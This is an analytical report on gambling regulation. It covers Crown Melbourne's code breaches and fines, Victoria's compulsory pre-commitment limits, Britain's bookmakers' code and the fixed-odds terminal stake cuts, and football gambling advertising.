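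The royal commission began only after an inquiry in New South Wales found Crown's parent company unfit to run a casino there. It could compel evidence and question executives in public, which made it much harder to put off than a periodic review. Early on, the commissioner, Ray Finkelstein, asked Crown's directors to disclose anything that might be a breach. *Appendix G* of the Royal Commission into the Casino Operator and Licence includes among these disclosures "thousands" of entries to the casino by self-excluded people since 2010. Crown did not volunteer the long gambling sessions, although its regulator had criticised them three years earlier.

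### The fine

In October 2021 the royal commission found that Crown had consistently breached its code for many years, and so had breached a condition of its licence. The state parliament then passed a law allowing the regulator to punish Crown for conduct the commission had uncovered. In November 2022 the regulator fined Crown A$100 million, the new maximum, for failing to step in when customers gambled for long periods without a break, as they often did.

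It fined Crown another A$20 million over the plastic picks that some customers used to hold down a machine's play button, so that the machine kept betting without them. Crown had handed out branded picks until early 2018. In March 2019 the regulator ordered Crown to take all reasonable steps to stop customers from holding down the buttons this way. Crown's staff confiscated the branded picks but only discouraged customers from using other objects, such as credit cards.

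Crown admitted serious misconduct but asked for modest fines. It said that the code breach was not deliberate, that it had misunderstood what "long periods" meant, and that it had since reformed. The VGCCC rejected all of this. It inferred from the 2018 warning and the money at stake that Crown had likely put revenue first knowingly. Crown offered no evidence of who had misunderstood the code, or how.

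The regulator's estimates of the number of breaches were weaker. It multiplied the 18 register entries by the number of days in twelve years to get 78,840, which it called very conservative. It then estimated how many visits problem gamblers had made over the same period, and concluded that Crown had probably failed more than a million times to intervene. This figure assumes that every such visit included a long session without a break, which cannot be right. The regulator used it partly because Crown did not supply the detailed information the regulator had demanded. The register is good evidence that the failures were routine, but the total number is unknown.

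The VGCCC (2022) called the fines a record and urged every gambling licence holder to read the decision. At the casino's 2018 rate, A$100 million was about 20 days of gamblers' spending, and the breach had lasted twelve years. Still, Queensland's regulator could not have fined a venue anything for ignoring its code. Victoria's could fine Crown because following the code was a condition of its licence, but it did so only after an inquiry with much stronger powers had shown that Crown had broken the code.

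### What the state changed at the casino

BNN Bloomberg's *Problem gamblers let loose for 24 hour sessions at Crown casino* reported that Crown, though unfit to hold its licence, had two years to reform and kept operating under a special manager. By 2022, Crown had set up alerts for loyalty members who had played for three and a half hours. The regulator also banned it from bringing back free bingo and subsidised bus trips for older people, two promotions it had dropped during the inquiry. Until 2018, people who took the bus trips had to stay at the casino for at least four hours.

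The most important reform took the decision away from staff. Since 2015 every gaming machine in Victoria had offered YourPlay, which let gamblers set limits on their time and losses, but using it was optional and they could keep playing after reaching a limit. Crown's academic panel reported that in most trials of similar voluntary schemes, only 1 to 5 per cent of people signed up. The royal commission recommended making limits compulsory and binding on the casino's machines, with a break of at least 15 minutes after three hours of play and a maximum of 12 hours of play a day.

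Compulsory cards and limits took effect on Crown's machines on 14 December 2023, according to VGCCC's *Setting limits with YourPlay*. AAP's *Crown slapped on knuckles for pokies rule breaches* reports that customers who reach their limit cannot use a machine for 24 hours or seven days. It also reports that the regulator censured Crown in 2025 because 22 people were able to keep playing after reaching their limits, and another ten had used cards linked to accounts that were not in their legal names. These failures happened over about eight months at a casino with thousands of customers a day. They are also much easier to establish than a failure to notice distress, because it is a simple matter of fact whether a machine locked the customer out.

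Crown's other obligations still depend on its staff and security systems. In October 2025, the VGCCC fined Crown A$100,000 in a case about an excluded person (*Decision and reasons for decision*, 2025).

### What applies to pubs and clubs

The state has also tightened the rules for hotels and clubs, though not as far. Their gaming rooms must close from 4 am to 10 am, and new machines must run more slowly. Customers can withdraw no more than A$500 per card in 24 hours, which addresses the loophole that Rintoul's interviewees described. Times News Group's *Extra reforms to be trialled for pokies venues* lists these measures along with a cap on the number of machines until 2042. All are statutory, and none requires staff to judge whether a customer is in trouble.

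Compulsory cards have been slower to arrive. The government planned to extend them to other venues by 2025. Parliament passed the necessary law in May of that year, but the government at the same time postponed a trial that was about to begin, as VGCCC's *Gambling Legislation Amendment (Pre-commitment and Carded Play) Bill 2024* (2025) records. Premier of Victoria's *New Trial To Help Prevent Gambling Harm* then announced a trial for September to November 2025, in which customers at the chosen venues had to use a card but could choose whether to set a loss limit. Katherine Copsey, a member of the state's upper house, called it a "diluted trial" in a debate recorded by the Parliament of Victoria (2025), and asked why the government needed it when Crown had used compulsory limits since 2023.

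The government planned to defer the statewide scheme until well after the 2026 election, according to a CathNews summary of an ABC News report. At the end of 2025, the VGCCC's *YourPlay* page still listed only a requirement that the system be available on every machine. Compulsory limits therefore appear to apply in 2026 at the casino but not in pubs and clubs, where Victorians lost about A$3 billion on gaming machines in 2022–23.

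### Whether any of it reduced harm

The evidence on the casino is encouraging but thin. According to CathNews, losses on Crown's machines fell after compulsory cards came in, and some of the company's fiercest critics now hold it up as an example, but the article gives no figures. Some gamblers may have moved to pubs and clubs, where they could still play without a card, so the state's total losses could have fallen by less than the casino's, or not at all. An outcome evaluation would need to follow the same people across venues, which is difficult while most of them can play anonymously.

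The evidence that removing cash machines in 2012 reduced spending is stronger than any evidence for the promise that staff would step in. Rintoul and colleagues cite a 9 per cent fall in real spending on gaming machines across the state afterwards. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other causes may have contributed, and their interviewees thought the effect of having to ask staff for money had since worn off.

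Clubs have noticed the gap in the evidence on compulsory cards. In *Victoria sets September start for mandatory carded play trial amid industry concerns*, Focus Gaming News quotes Andrew Lloyd, head of Community Clubs Victoria, complaining about the cost of extra staff and the quality of the technology. He also urged the government to publish its findings from Crown before extending the scheme. The request was reasonable, even though clubs have an interest in delay, because Crown's machines had by then run with compulsory limits for more than a year and a half.

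## The British bookmakers' code for high-stake machines

The studies of Queensland's and Victoria's codes mostly checked whether venues kept their promises. In Britain, researchers also tried to measure whether a code changed how people gambled. They could do this because betting shops in one region started using the code a month after the rest. The code came from the Association of British Bookmakers, the trade body for betting shops, and was aimed mainly at fixed-odds betting terminals, machines on which customers could stake up to £100 on a single spin of virtual roulette. Within about five years of the code's start, the government imposed two rules of its own, the second of which cut the maximum stake to £2.

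### The 2003 deal

The terminals reached betting shops because they fell outside the legal definition of a gaming machine. The law allowed a shop only two gaming machines, with a top prize of £25. In January 2003 Tessa Jowell (2003), the minister responsible for gambling policy, told parliament that bookmakers were installing more and more machines that offered virtual casino games with prizes of up to £50,000. The government was already planning to let each shop have four gaming machines with prizes of up to £500.

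Later that year the bookmakers accepted a code of conduct that limited each shop to four terminals and restricted the casino games on them to roulette. The government said the machines were "on probation". The Campaign for Fairer Gambling, a pressure group that wanted much lower stakes, argued in a later submission to government that bookmakers had agreed only to limits that would not hurt their profits. It said they got round the roulette restriction by adding blackjack and other table games, and that the government never explained how the probation would work. It also argued that ministers could have refused to license the shops instead.

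The deal was made under a real threat of legislation. In September 2004 another minister, Richard Caborn, said in a written answer in Hansard (2004) that the coming Gambling Bill would bring the terminals under statutory regulation. He was waiting for independent research on how people used them. The Association of British Bookmakers, which represented the industry on probation, had commissioned that research at his request.

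The Gambling Act 2005 brought the terminals under statute by legalising them as B2 gaming machines, the class with the highest maximum stake in the country. The limit of four per shop was useful because it was easy to check and stopped bookmakers from filling their shops with terminals. But the Act also gave bookmakers secure legal status for a product that the government might have removed. IGGBA, the online gambling association, had got much the same result when the regulator's licence conditions followed the association's code.

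### What the bookmakers promised in 2013

Ten years later the terminals were under review again. The Gambling Commission, Britain's regulator, advised the government in 2013 that a customer could quite possibly lose several thousand pounds in an hour of normal play. About 6 per cent of sessions ended with a loss of more than £100. DCMS's *Evaluation of Gaming Machine (Circumstances of Use) (Amendment) Regulations 2015* (2016), a report by the government department responsible for gambling, gives these figures. It also gives survey estimates that 7.2 per cent of people who used machines in betting shops were problem gamblers, compared with 0.6 per cent of all adults. The rate was nearly as high, at 6.3 per cent, among people who played slots, bingo or casino games online, so the terminals were not a unique danger.

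The Association of British Bookmakers launched its Code for Responsible Gambling and Player Protection in September 2013, when Labour politicians, councils and faith groups were pressing for action. The code promised better staff training, more advertising of responsible gambling messages, and improvements to age checks and self-exclusion. It also introduced mandatory warnings on the machines and limits that customers could choose to set. PoliticsHome's *Player protection key to new responsible gambling code* quoted Mark Griffiths, a professor of gambling studies, who called some of the measures he had helped to draft "innovative and potentially world-leading".

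The regulator was much less impressed. The campaigners used a freedom of information request to obtain a briefing written for the Gambling Commission's board in March 2014, the month the code took effect. According to the briefing, quoted in Campaign for Fairer Gambling's *Why hasn’t the Gambling Commission cracked the bookmakers’ code?*, the code was "composed largely of measures that the industry ought to have been delivering already", or was already delivering for other reasons. The training standard did not go beyond existing principles. Staff were supposed to learn to spot signs of problem gambling, but the association had not yet listed them. Bookmakers had promised to stop advertising the terminals' casino games in their windows, but they had already stopped some time before.

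The briefing also recorded promises in the draft that the final code weakened or dropped. The draft promised that demonstration games and free plays would pay out at the same rate as paid games, so that they could not mislead customers about their chances. The final code left this out. The draft also promised to train staff to respond when a customer's card payments were "outside the normal parameters for that customer". The final code no longer mentioned what was normal for the customer, which made the promise vaguer and easier to keep.

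The campaigners chose which parts of the briefing to quote and may have left out more favourable ones. A code that repeats existing measures can still be useful, because it may bring careless companies up to the standard of careful ones. But if most of the measures were already in place, the gambling figures already reflected their effects, and nobody should have expected gambling to change much when the code began.

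### The Senet Group and self-exclusion

The campaigners say that ministers and the regulator thought the original code gave too little assurance that bookmakers were taking social responsibility seriously. In March 2014, as the code came into force, the association announced a review of it. One result was the Senet Group, launched in January 2015 and set up to oversee social responsibility. It represented the four largest bookmakers and a smaller one. There was also a television campaign with the slogan "When the Fun Stops, Stop", and the association's members had to give a fifth of their shop windows to responsible gambling messages.

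These were mostly passive measures. In a foreword to Revealing Reality's *In control* (2019), the Senet Group said its campaign had reached about 82 per cent of regular gamblers and that the slogan had passed into everyday speech. That is good evidence that people saw the advertisements, but not that anyone stopped gambling because of them. Derek Webb, who founded the Campaign for Fairer Gambling, called the group a public relations vehicle whose members knew nothing about gambling behaviour, in *The bookies FOBT Code gets an F for failure*. He also pointed out that no company from another part of the gambling industry had backed it.

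Webb's description seems too harsh in light of the group's later work on self-exclusion. Until then, anyone who wanted to be barred from every betting shop in a town had to fill in a separate form for each company. Bookmakers promised a central register in the 2013 code, but the regulator described progress as "very limited" in its briefing. The Gambling Commission then set a deadline of April 2016 for a national scheme. In December 2014, bookmakers began a trial in Chatham in which one form covered all ten shops in the town centre. Trials in Glasgow and London followed. According to slides by Malcolm George, the association's chief executive, on the website of the gambling charity GambleAware (2020), the scheme went nationwide in April 2016 and the Senet Group later took over its management.

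The national scheme therefore began in the month the regulator had demanded. Bookmakers might have introduced it without a deadline, since they had already promised it and the difficulty of the work could explain why it took time. In Chatham, for example, staff had to memorise faces from a file of photographs at the start of each shift. But the promise had been vague, and the deadline gave outsiders a date by which to check whether bookmakers had kept it.

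### How the limits and alerts worked

The machine tools were the newest part of the code. Customers could set a time or money limit before playing, and the terminal warned them when they reached it. Every terminal also displayed an alert once a customer had played for 30 minutes or put in £250. Neither tool locked anyone out, so customers could carry on after reading the message, as gamblers could under Victoria's optional YourPlay system.

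Each machine counted time and money by session, defined as uninterrupted use of one terminal. Webb objected that this was not how people gambled. Someone who put £200 into one terminal and moved to the next started again from zero, and could repeat this along the row or in the shop next door without ever seeing an alert. The definition was convenient because most customers played anonymously, so a terminal could not link them to their play on the previous one.

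The thresholds were also too high to trigger a warning in most sessions. The Campaign for Fairer Gambling's *Bookmaker measures fail to protect FOBT problem gamblers* cites a leaked estimate by the bookmaker Ladbrokes that 92 per cent of sessions would produce no warning. A low rate of warnings is not a fault in itself, because customers would soon ignore a message that appeared every time they played. But a customer could lose £200 in ten minutes without seeing a warning. The association later lowered the thresholds to £150 and 20 minutes, and according to George's slides the number of alerts doubled.

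Merrill (2015), in *Bookmakers' measures are failing to protect gambling addicts, report says*, reported that customers had set a limit in only 1,400 of 3.9 million sessions. The campaigners gave the same figure and said it came from data up to the end of 2014. The association did not dispute the figure in the reply that Merrill quoted, and in a separate statement on PoliticsHome it accepted that only a small percentage of players used the function.

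That is about 0.04 per cent, or one session in every 2,800. Suppose these sessions were typical, the average loss was £10, and nobody who used the tool lost anything. The average loss across all sessions would fall by less than half a penny. If the people setting limits would otherwise have lost ten times the average, it would fall by about 4p. Any real effect would have been smaller, and almost impossible to distinguish from the ordinary variation in how much people gamble.

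The Association of British Bookmakers' *Good odds* instead reported that about 85 per cent of players who set a limit walked away on reaching it. This may well be true, and it suggests that the tool suited the few who wanted it. But people who set a limit have already decided to be careful, and many might have stopped at the same point without a reminder. Webb also said that those who set their own limits chose amounts far above £250. If so, some stopped well beyond the standard alert.

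From January 2015, customers had to say yes or no to setting a limit before they could play. This was a sensible response to the low take-up, since people often ignore an option they have to look for, but a customer in a hurry could still press "no". In May 2015 the Gambling Commission required bookmakers to offer time and money limits on all the terminals' B2 games, which turned this part of the voluntary code into regulation before anyone had shown that it reduced harm.

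### What the evaluation found

In August 2015, the Responsible Gambling Trust, an industry-funded charity, published the main evaluation of the code, carried out by the research organisation NatCen. Most of the bookmakers who signed up put the code into effect on 1 March 2014, but those in the West Midlands waited until 1 April. The evaluation, *ABB Code for Responsible Gambling and Player Protection* (Salis, Wardle and colleagues, 2015), used that month to compare sessions in shops with the code against sessions in shops without it.

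A big sporting event or bad weather that March would probably have affected both groups, so it was unlikely to be mistaken for an effect of the code. The comparison still depended on gamblers in the West Midlands being similar to gamblers elsewhere.

Salis and colleagues used data that the terminals had recorded about customers with loyalty cards, who made up about one player in ten. According to the campaigners' account, the researchers noted that these customers had relatively high levels of problem and at-risk gambling. The sample therefore represents the average customer poorly, but it is quite good for testing the code, because these were the people the code was supposed to help.

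The researchers looked at four outcomes: session length, the amount of money gambled, the share of sessions that lasted 30 minutes or more, and the share in which the customer put in £250 or more. They found no statistical evidence that the code affected any of them. Alerts appeared in fewer than a tenth of sessions.

Two of those outcomes were a weak test of the alerts, because an alert that appears at 30 minutes or £250 comes too late to keep a session below that threshold. The alerts could have reduced the share of sessions reaching these thresholds only if customers learned to expect them and stopped early, which they had little time to do in the first month. The other two outcomes were fairer tests, because a customer who left after an alert would have had a shorter session and probably a smaller loss. But the alerts appeared in under a tenth of sessions, so they would have needed a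 fairly strong effect on the people who saw them to change the average much.

The evaluation was also limited to what the machines recorded, so it could not show whether staff had talked to distressed customers or whether people who excluded themselves had stayed away. Salis and colleagues described their study as an evaluation of early impact on machine gamblers, and the trust quoted the report's warning that it was "premature to conclude" whether the code was effective or ineffective. The association replied that the research covered only the first four weeks and that much had changed since then.

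These are fair points, and the campaigners overstated the result. Webb wrote that the study "conclusively" showed no impact after nine months. The researchers may have had data for most of 2014, but they had no untreated shops to compare after 1 April, so the later months could not support that conclusion. The study found no evidence of an effect in one month, which does not show that the code had no effect.

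But the association had said the code would help players gamble in a more controlled way, and it had no comparable evidence that this had happened. It could have learned much more by introducing the tools in some regions six months before others. Instead, it introduced them everywhere within a month, which ruled out a comparison that long. It may have had good reasons, since delaying a safety measure in half the country would have been hard to defend in the newspapers.

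The association had earlier paid Griffiths to assess the code he had helped to write. His report, *Responsible gambling initiatives and preliminary evaluation of the ABB Code of Conduct* (2014), was more favourable. Griffiths reported that staff interactions and self-exclusions had risen, with caveats about how shops recorded them. The increase may have been real, but shops that have just trained staff to record conversations will record more of them even if the number stays the same. The campaign paid the Australian researcher Charles Livingstone to review the report, and he called it "almost unfailingly positive", sometimes in contrast to its own material. The NatCen study was more valuable because each side had paid an academic who agreed with it.

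NatCen was not entirely independent of the industry either. Webb said that the trust received NatCen's report in May 2015 and held it until 20 August. The trust's public relations firm said the association had needed time to review the report because it had commissioned the research. There is no sign that the association changed the findings, which were unflattering. But it saw them about three months before the public did, while the government was still deciding what to do about the terminals. In July 2015, ministers rejected a request from about 90 councils to cut the maximum stake to £2.

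### Better news on age checks

Bookmakers have a stronger claim to success on keeping children out. Under a policy called Think 21, shop staff ask for identification from anyone who looks younger than 21, although the legal age for betting is 18. In test purchasing, a young-looking tester visits unannounced, tries to gamble and records whether staff step in. This checks an active measure directly, and because staff do not know which customer is the tester, it also shows what they do when they think nobody is checking.

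The large bookmakers had run such tests for years. The association opened a scheme for its independent members around the spring of 2014. According to the regulator's briefing that March, only 25 had signed up, although the association said it represented about a hundred independents and that its code was mandatory for members. About a year later, *Good odds* reported that every member was taking part and that the independents had caught up with the large companies' pass rates. It also said that betting shops as a whole did at least as well as other sellers of age-restricted products.

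That would be an impressive improvement, and it is plausible because the rule is simple, staff can tell whether they have followed it, and turning away a teenager costs a shop much less than turning away a regular who loses hundreds of pounds a week. But the association gave no pass rates, so readers could not tell whether shops were stopping nearly all the testers or only as many as a typical off-licence does.

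The House of Lords committee report *Gambling Harm* (2020) was far more negative. It estimated that 55,000 children aged 11 to 16 were problem gamblers and called the industry's efforts to prevent this "altogether unsuccessful". The two accounts do not necessarily conflict, because the committee covered all gambling, including online, where age is harder to check. Betting shops could have become very good at turning teenagers away while the total number of children with a gambling problem stayed high.

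### The £50 rule

On 6 April 2015, without waiting for the NatCen study, the government introduced a statutory rule for customers who wanted to stake more than £50 at a time. They had to load their money through staff at the counter or use a verified account, which required a working email address or mobile number. The government hoped that talking to staff would give customers a moment to think, and that accounts would show them how much they were losing. Customers who met either condition could still stake up to £100.

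Most customers avoided both routes. DCMS found that staff authorised higher stakes in only about 1 per cent of sessions, so the conversations that were supposed to protect people hardly ever took place. Verified accounts covered between 5 and 7 per cent of sessions and between 8 and 11 per cent of the money staked, although bookmakers marketed them heavily. Loyalty accounts, many of them anonymous, had covered about 4 per cent of stakes before the rule.

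The rule changed how people bet. In the second and third quarters of 2015, customers staked about £6.2 billion less in bets above £50 than in the same months of 2014, but £5.1 billion more in bets of between £40 and £50. The increase offset about 82 per cent of the decrease, so the total staked in bets above £40 fell by £1.1 billion, or about 10 per cent.

These sums are large because they include the same money each time it is bet. A customer who puts in £100, wins some of it back and bets again may stake several hundred pounds before leaving. Losses are much smaller, because bookmakers keep an average of one pound in every 37 staked on single-zero roulette. At that rate, £1.1 billion less in stakes would mean roughly £30 million less in losses over the half-year. This is a rough figure, since not every game was roulette and betting below £40 may have changed too. But doubling it to cover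 a full year gives about £60 million, close to DCMS's own estimate that the industry's annual revenue might fall by £66 million to £78 million.

DCMS offered two explanations for the shift. Customers might have been avoiding the checks to stay anonymous, with no more control over their gambling than before, or the checks might have made them think and decide to bet less. People who stayed below £50 played for longer, which could mean either that they were taking more care or that they were making more bets to compensate. DCMS found that the speed of play barely changed, with roulette players taking an average of 37.22 seconds per game before the rule and 37.33 seconds after it. These are averages, so some people may have slowed down while others sped up.

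The bunching just below £50 fits the first explanation better. Someone who had paused to reconsider might have dropped to £20 or £30, or stopped playing. Moving to the highest stake that needs no check looks more like an attempt to avoid the check. Even so, a customer who drops from £100 to £50 a spin will lose money more slowly, so the rule could have reduced harm without improving anybody's self-control.

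Campaigners thought the rule had failed. In a response on PoliticsHome, they pointed out that stakes and profits on the terminals were higher in the third quarter of 2015 than a year earlier. DCMS had estimated lost revenue by comparison with the earlier trend, so both claims could be true if the rule slowed growth without stopping it. The rule's effect is also hard to separate from that of other changes in 2015. The code's compulsory choice about limits began in January, the government raised the tax on the machines from 20 to 25 per cent in March, and the Gambling Commission brought in new requirements in May.

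Still, the rule probably had a larger effect than its critics had predicted. Webb had dismissed it before there were any results because the government expected it to cost bookmakers only £17 million a year. DCMS's later estimate was about four times as high, though it treated £78 million as an upper limit because of the other changes. The 2014 evaluation had found no measurable change from the voluntary code, while the new rule, a modest legal obstacle, moved billions of pounds in stakes within months. The two studies used different methods and periods, so their results can't be compared precisely. But customers could ignore the code's optional limit, whereas they had to deal with the new rule to stake more than £50.

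### How the maximum stake fell to £2

By October 2017 the government no longer planned to keep the £100 maximum stake. The gambling minister, Tracey Crouch, announced a consultation on four possible cuts and said that the responses to an earlier call for evidence had made it certain "that the status quo will not be maintained". In the same debate, recorded in Hansard's *Gaming Machines and Social Responsibility* (2017), the Conservative politician John Whittingdale said there was now information about the machines' effects that had not existed when a parliamentary committee examined them about five years earlier.

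Woods Whur, a law firm, cites more than 230,000 sessions in 2015–16 in which a customer lost over £1,000. All of them took place under the voluntary code, and nearly all after the £50 rule began. They were a small share of all sessions, but politicians could understand the figure without reading a statistical evaluation. A cross-party group of members of parliament had also called for a £2 maximum stake. IBTimes UK's *Bookies hit back at 'flawed' parliamentary report on betting machines* reported that George dismissed the group's findings as "the view of a tiny group of anti-betting shop MPs".

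The regulator, the Gambling Commission, was more cautious than the campaigners. Its *Advice related to gaming machines and social responsibility measures* (March 2018) recommended a £2 limit for slots games on the terminals and a separate limit for other games, including roulette. SBC News (2018) gave the second figure as £30 and called this good news for bookmakers, who feared that a £2 limit on roulette would "effectively kill their profitability". But Campaign for Fairer Gambling's *Backlash to Gambling Commission's prevarication over FOBT stake sends warning to government* noted that the advice was for "no more than £30" and that the Commission considered £2 consistent with it, which left the real decision to ministers.

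The government chose a maximum stake of £2 for every game on the machines, and the limit took effect in April 2019. A minister told parliament that the consultation had drawn more than 7,000 survey responses and over 240 submissions of further evidence (UK government, 2018). Matt Hancock, who headed the department, said the government had rejected "halfway measures" and called the machines "a social blight".

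Continued pressure from campaigners, councils and politicians probably explains why the government acted when it did. The House of Lords committee concluded that action on gambling harm came only in response to pressure of this kind. No single piece of evidence seems to have decided the matter. The government had known since 2015 about the NatCen study, which weakened the argument that the industry could deal with the problem itself. It had also known since January 2016 that the £50 rule had led many customers to bet just under the threshold, which suggested they would do the same with any threshold that left high stakes available.

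The committee also accused gambling companies of changing their practices "just enough" to avoid new regulation, and said this had worked well for them. The terminals only partly fit that description. Bookmakers offered new measures whenever the government threatened to act, and they kept the £100 maximum for more than 15 years after the 2003 deal, but the government eventually cut it to £2. Their code may have delayed the cut, but nobody can say by how long, because in 2013 ministers might have preferred a weak rule to a £2 limit even without a code.

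The new £2 limit works without anyone having to recognise a problem gambler. Terminals allowed one game every 20 seconds, so a customer staking the old maximum of £100 a game could, with very bad luck, lose £1,000 in just over three minutes. At £2 a game, losing £1,000 would take 500 losing games in a row and more than two and three-quarter hours. Compliance is also easy to check, because an inspector can try to place a £3 bet.

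It is much harder to tell whether the limit reduced harm. According to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *Gaming machines and social responsibility measures* (2018), an official review of the government's case for the change, the ultimate aim was to reduce gambling-related harm, which the amount of money passing through the terminals cannot measure. A gambler who gave up £100 roulette in a betting shop could play on a phone instead. The share of people who gambled online had already risen from 14 per cent in 2012 to 21 per cent in 2019, according to the House of Lords committee, so a further rise would not prove that the terminals' customers had moved online. The pandemic closed the betting shops within a year of the cut, so a simple before-and-after comparison has less than twelve months of normal trading under the new limit.

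## The British ban on gambling adverts during football matches

In 2019 British gambling companies promised to stop advertising on television during live sport, and there is little sign that they broke this promise. It was precise, and anyone with a television could check it, whereas Crown Melbourne's promise to act when customers gambled for "long periods" was vague enough to argue about for years. But the British promise covered only a small part of the gambling publicity around a football match. In August 2025 researchers counted 5,262 gambling logos and other references in the broadcast of a single match.

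### What the companies agreed to

The whistle-to-whistle ban, as the agreement became known, came from the Industry Group for Responsible Gambling, which publishes the industry's code on socially responsible advertising. *Gambling Marketing and the Premier League* (Rossi, Wheaton and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a ban on television gambling commercials from five minutes before kick-off until five minutes after the match ends. This includes the half-time break.

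The agreement bans adverts only before 9pm, according to the BBC's *One match, over 5,000 gambling ads*. After that hour, British broadcasters may show programmes unsuitable for children. A match that kicks off at 8pm has roughly reached the start of its second half by 9pm, so the agreement covers most of half-time but not the break straight after the match.

The ban also covers only television commercials. Bookmakers can still put their names on the boards around the pitch, on players' shirts and on the stadium. During the match, they can advertise on the radio and post about the game on social media.

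### The industry's evidence

The Betting and Gaming Council, the industry's main trade body, says the number of adverts children saw fell by 97 per cent (Jersey Evening Post, *Gambling ads during Premier League opening weekend nearly triple, study shows*). It is unclear who commissioned the analysis behind this figure, or which programmes and minutes it covered. If it counted television commercials during the restricted minutes, it was a check that companies did what they had promised, although it sounds like an evaluation of outcomes.

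A fall of that size across all television would be far more impressive, but hard to reconcile with research by McGrane and others. *Gambling Marketing and the Premier League* (Rossi, Moradipour and colleagues, 2025) cites that research as finding that the ban led to more gambling commercials in the unrestricted parts of broadcasts. Companies seem to have moved some adverts to before and after the match.

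The ban may still have done some good. A commercial can offer a free bet and show viewers how to claim it, while a logo on a board only reminds them that the company exists. Children who watch at half-time now see fewer commercials, which are the more persuasive of the two. But nobody appears to have measured whether they gamble less as a result, and Rossi and colleagues accept that direct harm from gambling marketing is difficult to prove.

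### What the Bristol researchers counted

Rossi's team at the University of Bristol has counted gambling messages over the opening weekend of every Premier League season since 2023. Sport Resolutions' *Study finds football fans received 11,000 gambling messages* reports that a television news programme commissioned the first study. Each count covers all the matches shown live in Britain that weekend, a day each of Sky Sports News and the radio station TalkSport, and social media posts by ten large gambling brands.

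| Opening weekend | All media | Live matches only | Matches shown | Live messages per match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10,999 | 6,966 | 6 | 1,160 |
| 2024 | 29,145 | 23,690 | 6 | 3,950 |
| 2025 | 27,440 | 21,815 | 7 | 3,120 |

A "message" is any single gambling logo or reference that a viewer could see or hear. For each camera shot, the researchers record the largest number of identical logos visible in each format, such as shirts or pitchside boards. A board that repeats a bookmaker's name ten times in one shot therefore counts as ten messages. The 21,815 messages in 2025 came from 3,841 appearances, an average of nearly six each.

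This method gives a lot of weight to a few images crowded with logos. In 2025 the bookmaker bet365 sponsored lead-ins, the short clips between the programme and the advertising breaks. They showed a virtual stadium that often contained 128 bet365 logos, and a longer version had up to 179. Lead-ins produced about a quarter of all live match messages that year. If each lead-in had contained 128 logos, about 43 showings would account for all of those messages.

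The counting seems reliable. Before the 2025 study, the researchers separately coded the same 12 minutes of footage and agreed almost perfectly. Comparing years is harder, because they adjusted their list of formats slightly in 2024 and the amount of football varied. Rossi and colleagues report that live match messages fell by 7.9 per cent between 2024 and 2025, but the 2025 weekend had an extra match and about five more hours of footage. Per match, the fall was about 21 per cent.

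The same adjustment weakens the most striking finding about the whistle-to-whistle ban. The researchers counted 10,027 messages within the restricted period in 2024 and 13,262 in 2025, which the BBC reported as an increase of 32 per cent. Per match, the increase was about 13 per cent. The share of messages that fell within the restricted period also depended heavily on who was playing. It was 91 per cent when Wolverhampton Wanderers played Manchester City, mainly because of the boards around the pitch. When Manchester United played Arsenal, the share was 13 per cent, and most of the messages that day came from lead-ins.

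Rossi and colleagues' counts show that the restricted period was full of gambling branding that the agreement allowed. They suggest that the ban "appears to have shifted more gambling marketing" into this period, but their counts can't show a shift because the researchers started counting when the ban was already four years old.

### Whether anyone broke the promise

Nearly all the messages in the Bristol figures for the restricted period were of kinds that the companies had never promised to remove. Sir Iain Duncan Smith, who chairs a parliamentary group on gambling reform, told the BBC that the industry had "not kept to their word", but the figures don't support that. Betano, one of the most visible brands, does not belong to the Betting and Gaming Council, so the ban does not bind it. Its share of live match messages rose from 5 per cent in 2024 to 27 per cent in 2025.

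In a statement quoted in Marketing Beat's *Premier League gambling ads increase by 165% in one year* (2024), the council objected more broadly that the study "fundamentally misunderstands" advertising and how it is regulated. The objection is partly fair, because a glimpse of a logo is very different from a commercial, and a total that treats them alike is a poor measure of how strongly viewers are being urged to bet. But if the council's own figure of 97 per cent leaves out logos, it does not account for viewers' exposure to them. A better measure might be the share of the broadcast in which any gambling brand was visible, which was 22 per cent in 2025 and does not depend on how many logos fit into one shot.

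The researchers' assessment of the industry's promise about safer gambling messages is less well supported. They found such messages in only 12 per cent of gambling appearances during live matches and compared this with an industry target of 20 per cent. According to Sport Resolutions, the council described that target as 20 per cent of television and radio advertising. Most of the appearances in the Bristol count were logos at the ground, which the target did not cover. On TalkSport, where the target did apply, 74 per cent of gambling appearances carried a harm reduction message. The companies may well have met their target even though most of the branding viewers saw carried no warning.

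Football's governing bodies introduced their own sponsorship code in 2024, developed with the council. It requires "a reasonable and proportionate portion" of sponsorship to promote responsible gambling, but doesn't specify how much. Its rules about children are more precise, requiring clubs to keep gambling logos off children's replica kits and out of family areas in stadiums. In a 2026 compliance statement, the FA and the other bodies behind the code report that children's kits carried no such logos, and that clubs with gambling sponsors on their shirts also sold adult versions without them. These bodies are reporting on their own sport, but any parent could check what they say about kits in a club shop.

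### Social media and the limits of the regulator

Complaints about gambling adverts on social media go to the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), the advertising industry's own regulator. Rossi and colleagues found that 371 of the 486 unpaid posts (76 per cent) that the ten brands published on X over the opening weekend of 2025 were outside the ASA's remit. The ASA's rules did not cover unpaid posts by the eight companies with registered offices abroad, mostly in Malta or Gibraltar, although all ten companies held British gambling licences. The figure does not include the brands' paid adverts on Facebook and Instagram.

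The ASA closed this loophole on 1 September 2025, two weeks after the count, but a post could still fall outside its remit because of its content. The weekend's most successful post was a poll shared by Sky Bet, with 3.1 million views. Sky Bet is registered in Britain, so the ASA already had authority over it. But the ASA told the researchers that the post was outside its remit because it was not directly connected to selling anything.

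These posts, which the researchers call content marketing, use jokes, polls and talk about the match, and leave out odds and offers. They made up 58 per cent of the unpaid posts and drew 92 per cent of the views. The ASA argues that people can generally recognise a bookmaker's posts as advertising. Rossi and colleagues disagree, because neither children nor adults could reliably do so in their online experiment with more than 650 participants. Even if the ASA is right, a regulator that lets a company advertise freely as long as it doesn't mention betting leaves the company an easy alternative.

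### The end of gambling sponsors on shirt fronts

In April 2023 Premier League clubs agreed to remove gambling sponsors from the front of their matchday shirts. The announcement coincided with the release of the government's White Paper on gambling reform (Kayed, 2025). The pledge did not take effect until the end of the 2025/26 season. Elizabeth Dunn, writing for the law firm Bird & Bird, explained that clubs could honour existing deals and sign new ones until then, and that the pledge did not apply to sleeves.

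The number of clubs with gambling sponsors rose before the change, from eight in 2023/24 to eleven the following year. Brown (2026), in *Premier League shirt reset opens door to finance tech and AI brands*, reports that betting companies were the main shirt sponsors of eleven clubs in each of the last two seasons before the change.

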